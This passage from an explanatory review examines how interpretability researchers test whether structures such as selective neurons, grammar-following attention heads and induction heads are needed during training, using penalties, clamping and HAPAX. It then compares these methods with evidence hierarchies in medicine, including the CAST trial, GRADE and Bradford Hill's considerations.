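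Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need to learn selectivity. They added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss, because ablating neurons in a trained network cannot answer that question. In ResNet18, an image classifier, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Much stronger penalties reduced accuracy. Two other networks lost most of their selectivity with little effect on accuracy, but did not improve. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improves when training prevents selective neurons from developing, but this was true of only one of the three networks.

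In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks form class-selective neurons that they can do without. They followed ResNet-50, a larger classifier, through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers, which have to distinguish the classes. Ablating selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, although ablating random neurons did even more damage at every stage.

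The researchers then applied a strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers. Networks penalized from the start were less accurate throughout training, while those penalized only from epoch 5 were almost as accurate as networks without the penalty. Starting the penalty after one epoch also did little harm. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are vestigial, meaning they were useful early in training but no longer are.

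This is better evidence than the rise and fall alone, because the researchers changed selectivity at different times. But strongly encouraging selectivity in the first four epochs also made the network much worse, so a large extra term in the loss may disrupt an untrained network whether it encourages or discourages selectivity. Networks also slowly recovered when the researchers removed the penalty after the first few epochs. The experiments suggest that early selectivity helps training, but they don't show that a network needs it to learn well.

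### Gradual change before a sudden jump

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon answered those perfectly but did badly on the rest until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

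The finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and each possible answer $c$, it computes approximately

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

with different weights on the terms. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer, while for other values of $c$ the terms tend to cancel. This network used five values of $k$, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. Removing any one of them increased the loss substantially, whereas removing other frequencies did no harm.

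Nanda and colleagues turned this explanation into two measures that they could apply at every checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when the outputs contain only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the outputs contain everything except the key frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory. The measures divided training into three phases:

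| Epochs | Inside the network | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the examples and does not use the key frequencies | Good on training pairs, poor on new ones |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Hardly changes |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The remains of memorisation disappear | Suddenly good on new pairs |

The circular method therefore developed over thousands of epochs before the jump. The loss on new pairs also stayed high and then dropped suddenly. Loss has no threshold like the one in the accuracy score, so that threshold cannot fully explain the delay. During the delay, memorisation still interfered with the answers. Training included weight decay, which favoured the circular method and eventually removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not grok.

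This evidence is stronger than an ordinary match in timing, because the indicator comes from a mechanism that the researchers had already tested by ablation. That also makes the indicator hard to use as an early warning, since they needed the finished network to find the key frequencies. Even then, they could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come. Larger models also have many more circuits, and Nanda and colleagues say finding this one took a lot of manual work.

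### When a model temporarily gets worse

A mechanism can also appear before the part that limits it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the name task in Pythia models. Early in training, the models temporarily prefer the repeated name, "John", to the right answer, "Mary". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout this period, so the problem didn't show up in overall loss. All nine other runs they tested at that size had a similar dip, with an average low of 27.7%.

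Dahiya and Blondin suspected that the models learn to copy repeated names before they learn to suppress them. They selected heads that seemed to cause the wrong preference, then tested them on separate prompts. Replacing each head's final output with its average over prompts without a repeated name moved the logit difference towards the right name in all three model sizes they studied closely. To check that the heads were copying, they replaced the information the heads received from the first "John" with that of another name, and the heads then supported the other name.

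They also found the head that did most to suppress the repeated name in each finished model and traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, that head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at the model's low point. A thousand steps later, as the model recovered, it gave 85%. Copying the head's final weights into the model at its low point raised the logit difference from −0.75 to 0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value of 3.79. The same experiment closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

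Dahiya and Blondin's account rests on interventions on both processes at the low point, as well as on timing. The transplant shows that a suppressing head could have helped the early model, but it succeeded only partially, so other changes may also have contributed to the recovery. The evidence for the two processes is limited to those three Pythia sizes. In two GPT-2 runs and in OLMo, information about the repeated name also harmed performance early and helped later, but Dahiya and Blondin did not establish that the same mechanism was responsible.

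Dahiya and Blondin also could not explain why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once a model has started to copy the wrong name, or the training data may favour that order. They say that testing these explanations would require changing the data, or altering how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression.

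## Intervening on the training process

To test whether a network needs a structure in order to learn, a researcher can retrain it with the structure blocked, delayed or encouraged. This can be done by adding a term to the loss, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selective neurons, by holding some activations at chosen values throughout training, or by changing the training data. Chen and colleagues used a loss term on BERT's grammar-following attention heads. Their study is the best worked example because researchers have tried most of the other designs on such heads and obtained conflicting results.

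### Conflicting evidence about the grammar heads

Clark and colleagues found the heads in 2019 by observing BERT after training. That year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that pruning such heads damaged a model more than pruning other heads.

A more recent experiment gave a weaker result. Four attention heads in GPT-2 small usually attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, gave the model openings such as "The flower by the bed is" and forced these heads to attend only to "bed". If the model relies on these heads to find the subject, it should prefer "made" to "blooming" as the next word. The researchers measured this preference on a scale where 1 matches the model's behaviour on "The flower is" and 0 matches its behaviour on "The bed is". Redirecting the heads lowered the average only from 0.94 to 0.72.

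Timkey and Linzen also redirected random sets of four other heads and resampled the results 100,000 times. The random heads affected the choice between the two test words more than the grammar heads did in 12.3% of the resamples, too often to conclude that the grammar heads are special. When they compared the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%. They suggest that the model may hold the same information elsewhere, or that the heads mattered earlier in training and are now vestigial. They could not test the second idea because GPT-2 has no public training checkpoints.

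Comparing finished models did not support the case for the heads either. Across the 25 MultiBERTs, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either grammatical accuracy or loss, reporting $R^2$ values of −317 for grammar and −2,821 for loss. A squared correlation lies between 0 and 1, so we cannot tell from these figures how weak the correlations were. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* points out that the seeds may also have differed too little in SAS for an effect to show.

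The order of events during training was more encouraging. Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times with different seeds. About 20,000 steps into each run, the attachment score rose abruptly and the loss began to fall steeply. Grammatical accuracy started its own sharp rise just after the attachment score levelled off. To date these changes, the researchers looked for the step $t$ at which a score $f$ accelerated most:

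$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \big\{[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t-\Delta)]\big\}$$

If accuracy is 0.55, 0.56 and 0.66 at steps 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000, the gain per interval grows from 0.01 to 0.10, so the acceleration at step 20,000 is 0.09. Both jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of accuracy, so a scoring threshold did not create them.

### A penalty on grammatical attention

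To test whether the heads brought about the grammar, Chen and colleagues trained new models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is BERT's ordinary loss for predicting hidden words. $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, which the researchers obtained from an automatic parser. In "The bird builds ugly nests", $D(\text{builds})$ contains "bird" and "nests", and $D(\text{nests})$ contains "ugly". The quantity $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model connects two such words:

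$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h} \alpha_{ij}^{(h)} + \max_{h} \alpha_{ji}^{(h)}$$

Each maximum covers every head $h$ in every layer. If the strongest attention from "builds" to "nests" in any head is 0.6, and the strongest in the other direction is 0.3, then $\gamma$ is 0.9. Because $\gamma$ uses maximums over all heads, the penalty still applies if the pattern moves to a different head.

The constant $\lambda$ sets the direction and strength of the pressure. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes grammatical attention and suppresses SAS, while a negative one rewards it. For suppression the researchers used 0.001. The penalty can still be sizable because it sums over every linked pair in a 512-token passage. With 400 pairs and an average $\gamma$ of 0.9, it would be 0.36, compared with an ordinary loss of about 2.

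The table gives averages over three seeds, first after 100,000 training steps and then after 300,000. The researchers trained each model further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Treatment of SAS | Loss | GLUE | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.74 | 0.74, then 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.69, then 0.73 | 0.67, then 0.62 |
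| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.59, then 0.63 | 0.74, then 0.77 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.75, then 0.76 |

When SAS was suppressed throughout training, neither the attachment score nor grammatical accuracy made its usual jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that SAS is necessary for grammatical ability to develop. The scores support a weaker claim, that models learn some grammar without SAS but learn it much less well. Guessing would give 0.5 on BLiMP. After 100,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 0.17 above chance and the ordinary models 0.24, so the suppressed models had about 70% of the ordinary models' gain. After 300,000 steps, they had about half. Chen and colleagues accept that the suppressed models eventually find other ways to represent part of the grammar.

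Three seeds also leave the size of the effect uncertain. The gap of 0.07 at 100,000 steps was about twice its standard error, and the researchers judged it significant with a one-sided test. The gap grew to 0.13 by 300,000 steps, but the scores varied more between seeds, so the gap was still only about twice its standard error.

### Whether the damage was specific to grammar

Suppressing SAS raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.02, so the models became worse at predicting words in general. A worse model might make more grammatical mistakes even if SAS had no special connection with grammar.

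Two comparisons within the table count against this explanation. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss as ordinary models after 100,000 (1.76 against 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score (0.73 against 0.74), but their grammar score was much lower (0.62 against 0.74). The promoted models had the highest loss and the lowest GLUE score, but their grammar was as good as that of ordinary models. General quality and grammar can therefore vary separately, though with three seeds, each comparison is rough.

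It is harder to rule out that the penalty affected something closely related to SAS. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues found that suppressed models did attend less to nearby words, and that they first improved at using longer stretches of context. Losing attention to nearby words might harm the models' grammar even when that attention doesn't follow grammatical links. A useful control would penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words at the same distances.

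Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the structure responsible may be something strongly associated with SAS rather than SAS itself. They reply that when they made the attachment score jump at different times, the jump in grammatical ability still came after it. This is good evidence that the two are linked, but an intervention that sped up or slowed down learning as a whole would also shift both jumps.

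### More of the structure did not mean better grammar

Promoting SAS made grammatical ability appear earlier, but it did not clearly produce the higher grammar score that might be expected if SAS improves grammar. After 100,000 steps the promoted models scored the same as ordinarily trained ones, and their small lead after 300,000 steps was well within the error. Grammar in the promoted models began to improve before the attachment score had finished rising, so Chen and colleagues suggested that SAS only has to reach a certain level.

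A threshold would also explain why the 25 MultiBERTs showed no correlation. If every seed produces more than enough SAS, differences in the surplus would not affect grammar. Researchers would have to train models with many penalty strengths to find such a threshold.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied a similar penalty to a two-layer GPT-2, with $\lambda$ at 0.001 and 0.01. With the weaker penalty, the attachment score rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the stronger penalty prevented nearly all of the rise. After the point in training when the heads normally form, grammatical accuracy was highest without the penalty, lower with the weak penalty and lowest with the strong one. A causal effect would produce this ordering, but so could the greater collateral damage from a stronger penalty, and the result comes from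 only one model at each strength.

Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well a model's word predictions match the time people take to read each word. In ordinary training, this match improves until around when specialised heads form, then worsens. Switching off single heads at various checkpoints did not explain the decline, and no correlation between a head's specialisation and the effect of removing it was significant after a Bonferroni correction. Yet models trained with the grammar penalty generally ended with a better match than the ordinary model. One explanation is that the formation of the heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and removing a head from an existing checkpoint cannot undo that.

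### Suppressing the structure for a short time

Chen and colleagues also lifted the penalty partway through training. After 100,000 steps, models that had the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary models (1.75 against 1.77). The researchers chose 3,000 from several stopping points because it gave the lowest value of that same loss, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. The advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

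The later stopping points are more informative. At around step 6,000, the loss of the suppressed models started to fall rapidly even though they lacked SAS, as if they had found another strategy. Removing the penalty during this change led to worse results on every measure than removing it earlier or later. After long suppression, the attachment score no longer made its usual jump even when the penalty was removed.

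The outcome of a training intervention can therefore depend heavily on when it starts and stops. An experimenter who had tried only a release at step 6,000 would have seen severe damage and might have attributed it to the missing heads, even though changing the loss at that point in training caused much of it.

### Holding activations fixed during training

A network can adapt to a penalty in unplanned ways. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a more direct method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen activations with the values a perfect mechanism would produce, and let gradient descent adjust the rest of the network. They compare this to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular cells in a living brain.

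The networks were transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each. Each input contained two labelled images and a third image to label, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. At first it learned only to pick one of the two labels in the input, which made it right half the time. After a long plateau, its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

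The researchers first used clamping to help explain why there were several of these heads. Removing any one second-layer head from the finished network had almost no effect, except that removing the strongest lowered performance by about one percentage point. They then trained new networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Whichever head they left on, the network eventually learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it, which ablating the finished network could not have shown.

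The researchers then looked for the cause of the sudden jump. They suspected that several parts had to develop together, with none of them useful alone. A simple version of their mathematical model has three numbers whose product should equal 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the push on $a$ is only about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are small. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises the push to 0.9, so $a$ improves quickly and smoothly. A sudden jump in the whole can hide parts that would improve gradually if the others were already in place.

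The induction circuit behaved similarly. When the researchers supplied a perfect attention pattern for finding the right label, the network learned to copy the label smoothly, with no plateau. When they supplied perfect copying instead, a short plateau and a jump remained. The jump mostly disappeared once they also supplied the first layer's function, which is to pass on information about the previous item. Singh and colleagues conclude that the jump comes from three parts interacting: passing on the previous item, matching it to the current one, and copying the label.

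Checkpoints from ordinary training would have suggested that copying also develops in a jump. The researchers inserted a perfect matching pattern at each checkpoint and measured the loss, much as Nanda and colleagues measured progress towards grokking. Copying seemed to develop abruptly in this test because, in that run, it had developed alongside the unfinished matching mechanism.

Clamping has its own difficulties. The researchers initially tried to hold the first layer constant by giving it weights from a fully trained network. Learning was much faster when those weights came from a network with the same random starting point. The result therefore depended on which network supplied the weights, so they switched to clamping activations. Even then, one of the clamps made the task slightly easier than it would have been with a real first layer. The method also requires knowing what perfect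 activations would look like, which is possible for a two-layer network with a known algorithm but not for most behaviours of a large model.

### Removing the reason to copy

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, while Yin and Steinhardt suggested that they help function-vector heads to form. To test these hypotheses, researchers need a language model trained without induction heads.

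Aoyama and Wilcox trained a model with a penalty on copying-style attention. Induction heads hardly formed and the in-context learning score fell. But around the time the heads would have appeared, later words briefly became harder for the model to predict than earlier ones. The penalty itself may have caused this, because it grew as soon as the model began to copy.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed the incentive to copy without adding a penalty. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already appeared together in the same passage. The excluded positions are

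$$M = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

If "Mrs Dursley" occurs twice, the training loss omits the second "Dursley", which an induction head could have copied from the first. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The researchers trained one 1-billion-parameter model with this rule and another with the ordinary loss.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its heads ever passed 80% on a standard test for induction-style attention, compared with 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads. The researchers also ran a kind of control that the grammar study lacked, to check that the loss of training signal was not responsible. They trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of excluded tokens, chosen at random. It copied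 with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

The main test used 34 tasks that required more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries. HAPAX averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's success came from repeating answers that happened to be among the examples. When the researchers removed those answers from the prompts, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models also developed the ability to do these tasks at about the same time in training.

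Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and the tasks still depended on them. This weakens the suggestion that many induction heads must develop first, but induction heads could still make a smaller contribution. Some copying survived, and Singh and colleagues had found that one induction head was enough in their toy network. A stricter version of HAPAX also excluded tokens that closely resembled earlier ones, and reduced copying by 89%. When the prompts did not contain the answer, the resulting model still did better than the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly.

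HAPAX also helps explain the original correlation between the heads and Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score. The two rose together largely because the score, which compares late tokens with early ones, was measuring copying. The score jumped in the ordinary model and got worse in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues computed it only on tokens that could not be copied, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models' scores were statistically indistinguishable.

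The main comparison uses one seed, but two runs with other seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on many of the tasks, so harder abilities that only larger models have might depend on induction heads without these experiments detecting it.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that left the incentive to copy in place but gave 1.7-billion-parameter models a purpose-built copying component. On repeated random sequences of one length, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. This suggests that ordinary transformers form so many induction heads partly because they have no easier way to copy. The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to how well a model copies, at least across different architectures.

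### Changing the data instead of the mechanism

Researchers can also change the training text without changing the loss or the network. In a 2024 study cited by Biderman and colleagues, Tian Qin and colleagues trained models on text of varying grammatical complexity. The mixture of text determined whether a model learned rules based on sentence structure or shortcuts based on surface patterns.

Such an experiment shows that the data affects the behaviour, but not which part of the network is responsible. Training on more complex sentences might strengthen the grammar-following heads and separately improve grammar through other components. Measuring the heads in each model would not rule this out, because the data could have changed the heads and the grammar independently. HAPAX has a similar limitation because it removes the reward for every way of copying a repeated pair of tokens. If an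 ability had disappeared, the researchers would still have had to show that the lack of induction heads was the cause.

Singh and colleagues got around this in their small networks by combining changes to the data with clamping. Increasing either the number of image classes or the number of labels delayed the sudden jump, but the two changes worked through different parts of the network. With the other parts clamped, more classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching.

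Data can also be used to control a chosen mechanism. Şahin and colleagues describe 2026 work by Wang and Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model by giving some tokens more weight in training than others. A reliable change to the data may be enough for a developer who only wants a model with better behaviour. Biderman and colleagues make this practical case for studying training, since a developer who sees an unwanted bias emerging could rebalance the data before the run ends.

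### Cost and scale

All of these tests require new training runs, and the models are small by current standards.

| Intervention | Largest model | One training run |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty or reward for grammatical attention in BERT | About 110 million parameters | About 39 billion tokens |
| Penalties on grammatical attention or copying in GPT-2 | Two layers | 10 billion tokens, about 70 hours on one graphics processor |
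| Clamped activations | Two attention layers | About 7 minutes on a 2018 laptop |
| No loss on copyable tokens (HAPAX) | 2.8 billion parameters | About 42 billion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model |

One 1-billion-parameter HAPAX run took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, estimated at the usual six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly ten times as many as one of the BERT runs. A proper test needs several runs, with different seeds, for each of an ordinary model, a treated model and at least one control. Şahin and colleagues stopped their random-exclusion control after 5,000 of 19,900 steps because they lacked the computing power to continue.

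Clamping may scale better than its difficulty suggests. Singh and colleagues estimate that each step takes about three times as much compute as a measurement on a saved checkpoint, but their clamped networks needed far fewer steps because most of the mechanism was already in place. If parts of larger models also learn quickly in isolation, a clamped run could take less compute than following the whole network through training.

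## How medicine ranks evidence, and where it puts mechanisms

Doctors often have a plausible account of how a treatment should work before anyone has compared treated patients with untreated ones. Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that arose in the early 1990s, consider such accounts weak grounds for treating anyone. They rank evidence by how researchers obtained it, and usually put reasoning from mechanisms last. Most interpretability research is about mechanisms, so it matters why doctors came to distrust this kind of reasoning and whether the same reasons apply to neural networks.

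### A typical hierarchy

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine published the ranking below in 2011 for judging whether a treatment helps. *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (Jerkert, 2021) describes it as fairly typical.

| Level | Evidence | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials, or n-of-1 trials | Combine all the trials on a question, or switch one patient repeatedly between treatments |
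| 2 | Randomised trial, or observational study with a dramatic effect | Let chance decide who gets the treatment, or find an effect too large to miss |
| 3 | Controlled study without randomisation | Follow treated and untreated people over time |
| 4 | Case series, case-control study or historical comparison | Describe treated patients, work backwards from the outcome, or compare with past patients |
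| 5 | Mechanism-based reasoning | Infer the effect from knowledge of the body |

Randomised trials rank above observational studies because they guard against confounding. When chance decides who gets a treatment, the groups should be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. In an observational study of about 6,000 women, those who took hormones had lower death rates from everything except cancer. Researchers had a mechanism to explain the benefit to the heart, as they believed that oestrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and made clots less likely. But women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones could hardly explain that, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. A later randomised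 trial suggested that the therapy was harmful, at least for women over 60.

Howick gives two reasons for caution about mechanisms. The body is so complex that researchers often miss some of the processes a drug sets off, and even a familiar process can respond unexpectedly. A 2006 review that Howick cites listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, give a deadly example of such a mistake, the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts so that they would not choke on vomit. When researchers eventually compared sleeping positions, they found that the advice had led to the deaths of tens of thousands of babies.

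According to Jerkert, a higher rank could credibly mean either that a design typically gives stronger evidence or that it does so under ideal conditions. It cannot mean that every randomised trial is better than every observational study. The right ranking also depends on the question. Some hierarchies put the n-of-1 trial alone at the top, which makes sense for a doctor treating the patient in the trial but not for an agency that wants the average effect in a population.

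### The antiarrhythmic drug trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In earlier studies, patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. Drugs could suppress the beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that US regulators had approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, for certain rhythm disorders. Their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

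The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether the extra beats diminished. They did in 1,727 patients, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the main comparison, in which chance decided whether they received the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows:

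| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes a second trial of the remaining drug, moricizine, which the researchers also ended early after excess deaths.

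The drugs had corrected the heart rhythm of every patient who entered the main comparison, at least at first. The error lay in assuming that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Doctors had used the beats as a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. In a simple linear model, the drug's total effect on the outcome is

$$\text{total effect} = ab + c$$

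where $a$ is the drug's effect on the surrogate, $b$ is the surrogate's effect on the outcome, and $c$ is everything the drug does to the outcome by other routes. A study that measures only the surrogate estimates $a$. Observing that patients with more extra beats die more often does not establish $b$, because heart damage could cause both, and it gives no information about $c$.

CAST allows a rough estimate of $c$. About 1.2 per 100 patients on placebo had an arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest, so suppressing the beats could have prevented at most 1.2 per 100. The drugs caused a net increase of 3.3 per 100. Unless suppression was itself harmful, the drugs' other effects must have added between 3.3 and 4.5 per 100.

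CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack in the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have wrongly applied the trial's result to many other heart conditions.

### GRADE

A fixed ranking can't distinguish a careful trial from a careless one. More than 100 organisations therefore use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), in which study design sets only the initial rating. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies start at low, because treated and untreated groups may still differ after statistical adjustment. *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, 2013) reproduces an older version in which all other evidence starts at very low.

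Reviewers then adjust the rating for the whole body of evidence on an outcome:

| Reason | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | The studies have flaws, such as assessors who knew which patients got the drug |
| Inconsistency | Down | The studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | Down | The patients, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in question |
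| Imprecision | Down | The data leave a wide range of possible effects |
| Publication bias | Down | Unfavourable studies may be missing |
| Large effect | Up | The treatment more than doubles or halves a risk (one level), or changes it more than fivefold (two levels) |
| Dose-response | Up | Larger doses have larger effects |
| Opposing confounders | Up | The likely confounders would have hidden the effect |

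A serious problem lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious one by two. Suppose several randomised trials show that a drug lowers cholesterol, but a panel wants to know whether the drug prevents heart attacks. The evidence starts at high certainty. The panel might take off one level because cholesterol is a surrogate for heart attacks and another because the trials were small, leaving the evidence at low certainty.

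In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about surrogates than about any other mismatch in outcome. They also write that when nobody has studied the patients in question, reviewers have to judge from mechanisms or similar conditions whether the known effect would carry over. They consider such judgments less secure than direct evidence.

Such a judgement can still be decisive. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19. The viral protein that these antibodies attach to was different in the later omicron variant, and the antibodies neutralised omicron much less well in laboratory tests. A World Health Organization panel strongly recommended against using them, without any new trial in patients, because this mechanistic evidence showed that the earlier trials no longer applied.

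### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Before GRADE, epidemiologists had a looser guide from the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped link smoking with lung cancer. In a 1965 lecture, he listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. The table also applies them to the claim that grammar-following attention heads help a language model with grammar.

| Consideration | Question about an exposure and a disease | Evidence on the grammar heads |
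|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | No significant correlation across 25 sibling BERTs |
| Consistency | Do different studies find it? | Ablation studies disagree |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to one disease in particular? | Suppressing the heads hurt grammar most, but also word prediction in general |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | The heads form just before grammar improves |
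| Biological gradient | Does more exposure mean more disease? | A stronger penalty on the heads did more harm, but promoting them brought no clear gain |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Finding the subject should help a model choose the verb |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Models learn some grammar without the heads, so the heads can't be the only route |
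| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the disease? | Preventing the heads from forming lowered grammar scores |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Other specialised heads also form as an ability appears |

Hill warned against turning the list into rules. None of the nine could prove or disprove causation, and he would not insist on any of them. He thought plausibility in particular was too much to demand, because it depends on the biology of the day, and that experiment could provide the strongest support. The grammar heads example shows why counting the criteria a claim meets would be misleading. Plausibility and analogy were easy to satisfy, while the experiment required new training runs and still left open whether the penalty had affected something closely related to the heads.

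### Whether mechanisms deserve more weight

Some defenders of evidence-based medicine think it ranks mechanistic reasoning too low. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010), by Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson, argues that weak mechanistic reasoning is no reason to dismiss the good kind, just as badly run trials are no reason to dismiss good trials. The paper accepts mechanistic reasoning as evidence that a treatment works if the chain from treatment to outcome has no important gaps and the reasoning allows for the body's complexity.

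Howick's example is a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Good evidence showed that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and by simple mechanics a wider airway makes breathing easier. Howick thinks this was enough to conclude that radiotherapy would help patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did. The same reasoning would not have justified the antiarrhythmic drugs, because nobody had established that reducing extra heartbeats would reduce deaths.

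Clarke and colleagues want a larger role for mechanisms. They defend Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's thesis that establishing a cause in medicine normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that could account for it, though one study can supply both. Their extreme example of why a correlation isn't enough is a randomised trial in which people prayed for patients who had left hospital years earlier. The patients in the prayer group had had shorter stays. Nobody should conclude that prayer changed the past, and Clarke and colleagues say this is because no mechanism could explain the correlation.

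Howick replies that the trial itself was weak. It found no significant difference in deaths, its main outcome. The differences it did find, in other outcomes, were small, and it was unclear whether the researchers had chosen those outcomes in advance. Howick adds that doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and that the mechanism of general anaesthesia is still poorly understood.

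Parkkinen and colleagues accept that several large, well-run trials with consistent results can establish a cause without details of the mechanism, but they consider this rare. They also distinguish between reasoning from a plausible story about a mechanism and assessing the evidence for each part of that story. Research on the HIV drug abacavir shows what such an assessment can achieve. About 5% of patients had a severe allergic reaction to the drug, and doctors could not predict which ones. Because the reaction resembled other drug allergies, researchers examined an immune gene and found that the reaction occurred only in people with one variant of it. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug, and the reaction has become much less common.

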